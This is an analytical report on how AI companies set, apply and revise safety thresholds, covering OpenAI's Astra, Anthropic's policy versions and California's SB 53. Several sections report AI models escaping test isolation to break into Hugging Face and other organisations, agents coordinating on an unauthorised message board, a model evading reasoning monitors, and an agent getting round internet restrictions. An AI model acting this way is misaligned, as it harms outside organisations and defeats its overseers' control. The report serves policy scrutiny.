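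| February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Treated as High | Safeguards before release and for large-scale internal use | Released with safeguards that critics dispute | OpenAI |
| June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 | Treated as reached | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Classifiers on the public version | Anthropic |
| June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2 | Judged not reached, less clearly than before | None | None required | Anthropic |
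| 7 August 2026, Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Not ruled out, on internal tests and expert opinion | Safeguards during development, and a halt until standards for them exist | Paused work that did not meet new controls | OpenAI |
| 1 September 2026, Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Reached, on attacks against well-defended software | Risk "sufficiently minimized" before release | Restricted release on 3 September | OpenAI; outside companies tested the model and its safeguards |

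In every case in the table, the company itself decided whether its model had reached a threshold, although outsiders tested some of the models and safeguards. The companies tended to act early. Only Astra's designation in September was a clear finding that a model had a dangerous capability. In the other cases where a company added safeguards, it did so as a precaution or because a model was getting close to a threshold.

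### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI had a reasonable case for not calling Astra Critical. The threshold refers to working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on two widely used, well-defended systems, a browser and an operating system, in which experts supervised the model but gave it no hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. It took 29 hours to break the browser. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra broke the official version in another 12 hours.

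Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, found less. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result as a reason to avoid the Critical label, but it accepted the label anyway. The label has some advertising value because it marks the model as exceptionally capable, but it also brought restrictions that customers would notice.

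The framework's requirements at Critical go further than the phrases most often quoted from it.

| What the framework says | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced new controls on 7 August, before the formal finding | Yes |
| "Halt further development" until standards for Critical safeguards and security exist | Paused the work that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest | Depends on the reading |
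| Have safeguards during development, whatever the release plans | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring | Apparently, by its own account |
| Minimise the risk sufficiently before release | Restricted advanced cyber work to selected testers and added monitoring | Followed the procedure; outsiders can't confirm the result |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | Was still planning the update on 18 August | No |

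It is hardest to judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to halt. When the company announced its new controls on 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt" for a Critical model.

OpenAI can defend itself in two ways. First, its framework requires the halt once a model has reached Critical, and in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. Second, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. If the list of 7 August counts as that specification, OpenAI did not have to halt, at least for work that met the list. But OpenAI wrote the specification and decided when it was complete, so its promise set no minimum for the length of the halt or the quality of the specification.

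OpenAI had put its largest planned training run for future versions of Astra on hold but, by its own account, restarted it on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. By the time the threshold formally applied, OpenAI considered the new requirements met and had nothing left to halt, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Still, the August measures had practical effects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

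For the release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal report, but OpenAI has published only a summary of it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

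It is less clear whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's other defences would therefore have to catch about one prompt in 12. Four outside companies looked for ways past the full set of defences and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI's own searches found some new ones, which it says it has addressed.

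Monitoring is the defence OpenAI has most reason to worry about. The monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than its predecessor, is less likely to write incriminating things in it, and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI also found that Astra respects restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, so there may be less misbehaviour to catch. But a company can fully comply with a rule to monitor its model even as the monitoring gets worse at catching misbehaviour.

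### How Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model for the general public. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

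The two statements are compatible, even though CB-2 is about well-resourced groups, because the test for CB-2 is whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Suppose a group has eight recent PhD graduates and lacks only the specialist. If a model corrects the graduates' mistakes and shortens their project from four years to three, it has helped them significantly. But if they would still fail without the specialist, the model has not reached CB-2.

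The distinction makes sense, but Anthropic can test it only indirectly, and it covers only one kind of help. A model that can't replace a specialist can still add a lot of risk. Suppose ten groups each have a 2% chance of success, and such a model raises each group's chance to 3%. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 18% to about 26%.

Anthropic also applied a different standard of proof to CB-2 than it had in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. OpenAI acted on the same degree of doubt about Astra. For CB-2, Anthropic acted on its best judgement, although it was less sure than before. The wording of the CB-2 threshold was also only a few weeks old.

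OpenAI's biology tests for Astra are a useful comparison because the company's Critical level in biology also concerns experts and new threats. OpenAI used four tests, each with a warning score that would suggest the model was near Critical. It published the results, so readers can see how close Astra came. On a test of predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, the warning score was 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also fell short of the warning scores on the other three tests. OpenAI calls the warning scores preliminary and expects to change them.

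Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It evidently used "threshold" loosely, since the formal finding on CB-2 was negative. It still added safeguards to the public version. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions were unaffected.

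A finding that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 might have changed little, because Anthropic doesn't promise a delay at that level. Its new classifiers may already have provided part of the wider protection that it does promise. The outside evidence Anthropic cites in the same summary, from METR, was about automated AI research, not weapons.

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page on a software company's documentation site, reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government export-control directive. This is a weak source for an important event, but a suspension of this kind would not have resulted from CB-1 or CB-2.

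### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known breach of these two years happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models. The models escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, which did not involve Astra, on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal-only research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards.

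*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) summarised METR's finding that about 700 agents, each a copy of a model working by itself, attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to try to get past a common hacking test.

OpenAI's framework only partly covers testing. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level for cybersecurity, and if the research model was too, the framework required OpenAI to have High-standard security controls in place while developing it. A High model also needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". More than a thousand agents working for days is certainly large-scale, but it is unclear whether a test counts as a deployment. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and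 major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

The framework also made testing more dangerous in one respect. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI commits to testing versions that almost never refuse a request on safety grounds. This is good practice, because a dangerous model would look harmless if it refused to answer. But the tested version therefore has fewer protections than the released one, and the main text of the framework sets no separate standard for containing the tested version. In retrospective tests, OpenAI found that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident.

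This is mainly a means-ends gap, because OpenAI followed the logic of its thresholds and still left the testing stage exposed. It had built its framework around release and severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach was far below that level and happened before any release. Yet OpenAI had warned of the danger in the framework in 2025, writing that a model able to escape its isolation could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk.

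Part of this case looks more like a gap between policy and practice. In its framework, OpenAI promises a review whenever it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If staff saw those signs and ordered no review, they broke an existing rule, but if nobody recognised them as evidence about safeguards, the rule was too vague to help.

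The independent investigation can't settle this because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI's own report.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5, whose level of misaligned behaviour it had rated as low in June. On 30 July it disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A weapons threshold such as CB-2 would not have caught this at any level.

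### What caused the pauses?

OpenAI's first pause came right after the Hugging Face incident, when it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also suspended reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August it gave both the incident and Astra's possible Critical status as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't want people to see the new measures as simply a reaction to the breach. But OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure, so the incident was probably the main cause of the two-week pause.

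In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's policy commits it to a delay only when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and it had not reported that any model had done so. None of its thresholds therefore required the pause, and the breaches during testing are a better explanation.

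OpenAI paused again in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, but in both accounts misbehaviour prompted it.

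On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. It had failed a test of alignment, which is how a model tends to behave, rather than of capability, which is what it is able to do.

The Critical threshold may still have contributed to the shelving. For a model at that level, OpenAI requires protection against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions, during development and before release. A successor to Astra would very likely be Critical too, so a tendency to exceed its authority would count against release far more than in a weak model. If so, the threshold set the standard of behaviour that the model failed to meet in the alignment test. This is an inference from OpenAI's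 rules, since the report of the shelving gave only the test result.

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

The two alerts at Google DeepMind probably changed little beyond the testing schedule. Testing more often takes few resources, and a company that sells security products has its own reasons to track how well its models can hack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in public use.

The evidence that the threshold mattered is stronger for Claude Opus 4. The safeguards Anthropic applied matched the ASL-3 safeguards it had described in advance. But OpenAI added a monitor for biological risks to its o3 model in April 2025 without classifying the model as High, so a careful company might have added a similar filter even without a threshold. Anthropic seems less likely to have added the security measures without one, because customers don't see them.

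OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place and no visible delay. The threshold may well have redirected work in advance, as in the Tarn example, because OpenAI had described the safeguards it was preparing for High biology models a month earlier, in June 2025. The test can't be applied to GPT-5.3-Codex yet because people still disagree about whether OpenAI put the required safeguards in place.

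CB-1 required protections for Mythos 5 that Anthropic had already been running for a year, and keeping them cost much less than creating them. The new classifiers also looked for distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. CB-1 doesn't require this check, but the check protects Anthropic's business, which suggests that Anthropic would have built much of the system for other reasons. CB-2 required nothing because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed it. The only visible effect of CB-2 was that Anthropic publicly admitted the judgement had become difficult.

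Astra provides the best evidence that a threshold changed what a company did. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required monitoring for training and tests that involved tools. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The incident had happened weeks earlier and hadn't involved Astra, so the threshold is the most likely reason for the extension. The extension was also costly, and customers hadn't asked for it.

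The threshold's effect on the release date is less certain. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it has not published the original schedule. Astra came out 27 days after the announcement of 7 August. The threshold is unlikely to account for all 27 days, because OpenAI was still evaluating the model and it was probably not otherwise ready that day. The incident also caused some of the delay, since OpenAI would have had to rebuild its test environments whatever Astra could do. The limits on advanced cyber work are more clearly a result of the threshold, although OpenAI already had an access programme for security professionals and would probably have kept some restrictions at the High level.

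## Are thresholds revised to fit new evidence or to avoid their cost?

When complying with a threshold would hurt its business, a company can rewrite the threshold instead of holding back a model. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all replaced their first versions. A company may make the same edit because it found a mistake in its threshold or just because it wants to release a model.

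### How to tell learning from weakening

Suppose a company has promised to add a filter to any model that scores above 70% on a biology test. A new model scores 78%, and the company raises the threshold to 85%. It may have done so because it found that the test rewards textbook knowledge and that people with the model's help did no better in a laboratory than people without it, or because it didn't want to build the filter.

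The date of the change is a clue to the company's motive, but it can mislead. If the company had raised the limit a year before any model came close, it would have had little to gain. Companies learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, though, so honest corrections tend to come then too. It would help to know whether the company had finished the laboratory study before it saw the score of 78%.

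When a company publishes its reason for revising a threshold, outsiders can check its thinking. The best reasons are about the danger and would hold even if no model were waiting for release. A change log listing the differences between versions makes it harder to change a threshold without explaining why. Approval from someone who gains nothing from the release is even better evidence that the revision is justified, but it is rare.

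Whether a revision tightens or loosens a threshold also matters, mainly when there are several revisions to compare. A looser threshold may be correct. But if the original thresholds were honest guesses, some should turn out too strict and others too lax. If both errors were equally likely, six corrections would all loosen the thresholds only 1 time in 64. Companies may have deliberately set cautious thresholds at first. They would then loosen them more often than they tightened them, but they should still tighten them sometimes.

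### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some lapses. Its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) records that its latest tests came three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

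Anthropic argued that the short interval had forced teams to rush, and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself. Still, it responded by relaxing the policy to match its practice, and a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify adding three months. The same version also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, so it did not only loosen the rules.

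Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, was also mixed. It added a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons. But Anthropic dropped its promise that, by the time it had models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. It first applied ASL-3 just 52 days later, by which time the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, which is probably true.

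The change to the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. The standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. It had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders recruited or coerced by a state. Version 2.2 exempted all insiders compromised by a state and sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard.

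Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It thought a widely shared trick for getting past the filters was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is about danger rather than cost, and Anthropic published it with a marked-up copy of the policy. But the argument is incomplete, because a single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model, and Anthropic could not take it back.

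In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who later led the work on version 3.0, writes that people at Anthropic disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought that even technical staff with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. The revision therefore ruled out an interpretation that Anthropic could hardly have satisfied by 22 May. Even if the exemption was justified, the approaching release is the most likely explanation for its timing.

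### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower promises to delay that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved the most demanding future ones, such as securing model weights against state attackers, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

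Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals against which it grades itself.

*Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) gives three main reasons for the change. The first is that test results were far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but hardly anyone is persuaded when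 it is unclear whether the threshold has been crossed.

Anthropic's other two reasons were that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that it doubted it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

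Karnofsky wrote more frankly that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown that competitors would not have to match. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. He thought the company could not protect its models against state attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or making an equally drastic change to its business.

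Karnofsky thought Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse by would-be weapon makers without something very like the old policy. The filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave those departments a common goal. He concluded that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He hoped that embarrassment over missing a published goal would still motivate people without the threat of a pause.

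Anthropic's reasons show that revising a threshold to fit new evidence can be the same as revising it to avoid the burden of keeping it. Anthropic had learned mostly how much it would lose by keeping its promise and how little a pause might achieve. It did not claim to have found that future models would be less dangerous than it had thought.

### Was the timing suspicious?

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so version 3.0 was not a sudden reaction to one test result. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but called the assessment more subjective than it would like.

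Version 3.0 removed this threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund (2026) for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic kept only a higher one, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals. Losing this requirement may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports cover similar ground.

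Anthropic has since clarified the remaining threshold twice, and both times it chose the interpretation that is harder to meet. Version 3.1, from April 2026, specified that progress itself must double, not just researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, from July, specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were only preventing a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, but AI kept it at the usual speed, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. That is a fair reason, but each clarification also delays the point at which the threshold's requirements apply.

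Judging by the weapons thresholds, version 3.0 seems to have saved Anthropic from a difficult decision within months. In June 2026, Anthropic found it hard to place Mythos 5 below CB-2, so it might well have been unable to rule out that the model had reached the old threshold for helping state programmes. The old policy would then have pointed towards the protections that Karnofsky considered out of reach.

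### What the critics replied

Much of the criticism was about trust. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported the change as the end of a pledge, and many people in AI safety saw it the same way. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objected that some people had based career decisions on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

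Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Some defenders therefore regard version 3.0 as a more honest statement of the same position. *A Matter of Trust*, a critical commentary also known as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the old exception required a less careful rival to get there first, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to reach a threshold and carry on.

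Some critics argued, less persuasively, that Anthropic had written vague thresholds and then used their vagueness as an excuse. When a participant asked whether anyone had proposed clearer ones at the time, nobody gave an example that had worked out well. A better objection was that Anthropic could have treated the ambiguity as a reason for alarm. It could have asked governments to step in because neither it nor its competitors could any longer show that their models were safe.

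Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they also thought a pause would have been a more credible warning than a report in which Anthropic admits high risk, and they worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding similar reports.

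Anthropic announced the change early, which was much better than quietly editing the policy just before a release, and its critics give it credit for this. But the old promise discouraged Anthropic from proceeding without adequate safeguards, while the new reports do so only if readers react to them. Anthropic may still pause, as it did in August 2026, but none of its thresholds required that pause.

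### xAI and Google DeepMind gave less explanation

Because xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the study, Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of each. They found that several commitments had become weaker without clear justification.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and described actions that it "would" take. The August version mostly used "may". For instance, xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but now said only that it may notify them. The comparison is a little unfair because a company can reasonably revise a draft before adopting it. But xAI had published the draft to meet its Seoul deadline, so outsiders had reason to take it seriously.

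xAI also found a way round its threshold without revising it. The August framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9% a week later. xAI explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A change log would not have recorded this exception, although its effect was the same as a revision.

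Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework made several definitions less precise. The previous version had defined the research threshold as a substantial acceleration from 2020–2024 rates, such as a doubling. The new one referred only to "historical rates". The company also replaced two cyberattack thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one general definition, and removed some examples from its weapons threshold. It had previously said it would update safety cases after release, but version 3.0 said only that it "may" do so.

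Models had set off Google DeepMind's alerts for cyberattacks and weapons in 2025, the same year as the revision. The timing looks suspicious, but the research threshold also became vaguer and had no reported alert, so the company may simply have wanted less rigid wording. Stelling and colleagues note that a company's practice can improve even as its public text becomes weaker, and outsiders can't tell whether it has without an explanation. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version was stricter in at least one respect, since it added the Tracked Capability Levels.

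### OpenAI's exception for rivals, and its planned rewrite

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's high-risk release, so OpenAI could weaken its safeguards without revising the text. Google DeepMind's framework has also allowed it to consider competitors' risks since version 3.0. One careless release could therefore loosen the requirements at both companies, and each could then cite the other as justification.

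The 2025 framework was also weaker than its predecessor on unfamiliar dangers. According to Stelling and colleagues, the original set up a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. They found no comparable commitment in the newer version.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its rules in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. A company that has just suffered a security failure seems more likely to tighten its rules, but the announcement alone doesn't establish what the new ones will require. OpenAI could add rules for containing models during tests while relaxing its requirements for releasing a Critical model. Any change to the Critical level deserves close attention because Astra has already reached it.

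### The main revisions compared

| Revision | Direction | Timing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Mixed: less frequent tests, but a new research threshold | After Anthropic found lapses in its own compliance | Rushed tests and overly rigid methods |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Mixed: a new weapons threshold, but no promise to define the next level's tests | 52 days before the first use of ASL-3 | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
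| OpenAI, April 2025 | Looser if OpenAI uses the exception | Three months before its first High biology model | Competitors' conduct |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Looser | Eight days before the first use of ASL-3 | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Mostly looser than the draft | A week before a model exceeded its honesty limit | No clear reason |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, 2025 | Mostly looser | The same year as two alerts | No clear reason |
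| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Looser on pauses and future safeguards, stricter on reporting | Two weeks after a threshold became hard to rule out | Ambiguous tests, politics and safeguards it couldn't achieve alone |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Stricter: its oversight trust can demand outside review | No particular model at stake | None in the change log |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear | Weeks before Mythos 5 was judged below the revised threshold | A closer match to the weapons threat |
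| OpenAI's planned rewrite, announced August 2026 | Not settled by the announcement | After the Hugging Face incident | Lessons from the incident and more capable models |

Anthropic explains its revisions best, which also makes it the easiest company to criticise, but its record has gaps. Williams and Freund found no explanation in version 3.0 for the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic's log links to marked-up copies of several smaller revisions but not of version 3.0. None of the companies is known to have needed independent outside approval for a revision.

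### Should a company be able to revise its own threshold?

A threshold that nobody could revise would probably be wrong within a year. Anthropic's original policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company judged that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. The original policy also had no separate threshold for AI research, which Anthropic added in 2024.

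Karnofsky adds that if people treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will promise only what they are sure they can deliver. He would have argued for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected changes to be so hard to make.

The opposing argument is that a company hasn't really bound itself if it can change its promise whenever the promise becomes inconvenient. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. Version 3.0 fits their prediction fairly well, although Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

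Both arguments are right, so it matters who can revise a threshold and how soon the revision takes effect. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

A company could bind itself in the short term and still be able to correct mistakes. It could apply stricter rules immediately but looser ones only to models it starts training after publishing the change. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard before its release.

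## Can a company be held to a threshold it wrote itself?

A company that ignored its own threshold used to risk little more than criticism. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks, and it penalises them if they disregard those frameworks or mislead the public about them. The law doesn't limit how capable a model may be. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach.

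### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Later training counts towards the total, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 3 × 10^25 to train it further.

The main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clause, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only large developers, so a smaller company that breaks these rules faces no fine under it.

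### What counts as a violation

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

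A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. With each new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and what else it did to follow the framework. Outsiders can then compare this dated account with what the company promised in its framework.

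The four kinds of violation are failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework. Suppose Tarn, the invented company that promised to install a filter before releasing a dangerous model, is a large frontier developer.

| What Tarn does | Likely position under SB 53 |
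|---|---|
| Releases the model without the filter | Violation, because Tarn broke its own framework |
| Claims the filter is working when it knows otherwise | Violation, because the statement is false |
| Removes the promise from its framework, publishes the change with a reason, then releases the model | Probably no violation |
| Reasonably and honestly announces that the model is below the threshold, but is wrong | No penalty for the statement, but Tarn may still have broken its framework |
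| Promised only "appropriate" safeguards, and releases the model with a poor filter | Hard to call a violation |

The easiest way for a company to avoid its own threshold is to change its framework, as in the third row. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give notice beforehand, and the law sets no standard for the justification. SB 53 would therefore have required xAI to explain its weaker wording of August 2025, but would not have prevented the change.

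The fourth row depends on an exception for good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only what a company says about its framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own promise could still be liable for breaking it.

### A fine worth minutes of revenue

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

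Gallagher argues that a fine of this size does little to deter the leading companies, and Anthropic's revenue figures support her argument. She cites reports from early 2026 that its revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, at which rate it would earn the maximum fine in about 26 minutes. In August, Reuters, citing one source, put the figure above $65 billion, which shortens the time to about eight minutes. At that rate, the company would earn the original $10 million in about 80 minutes.

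These revenue figures are uncertain because they come from press reports rather than audited accounts, and because they are run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. They also don't show profit. But even if the August figure were several times too high, the fine would still be tiny relative to revenue.

A company might have to pay more than $1 million, because the law doesn't specify how to count violations. A court could treat a release without three promised safeguards as one violation or as three. A finding that the company broke its safety promises could also drive away customers, and might help people who sue it for other reasons.

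The attorney general also needs the technical knowledge to spot a violation. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

### A second document for the law

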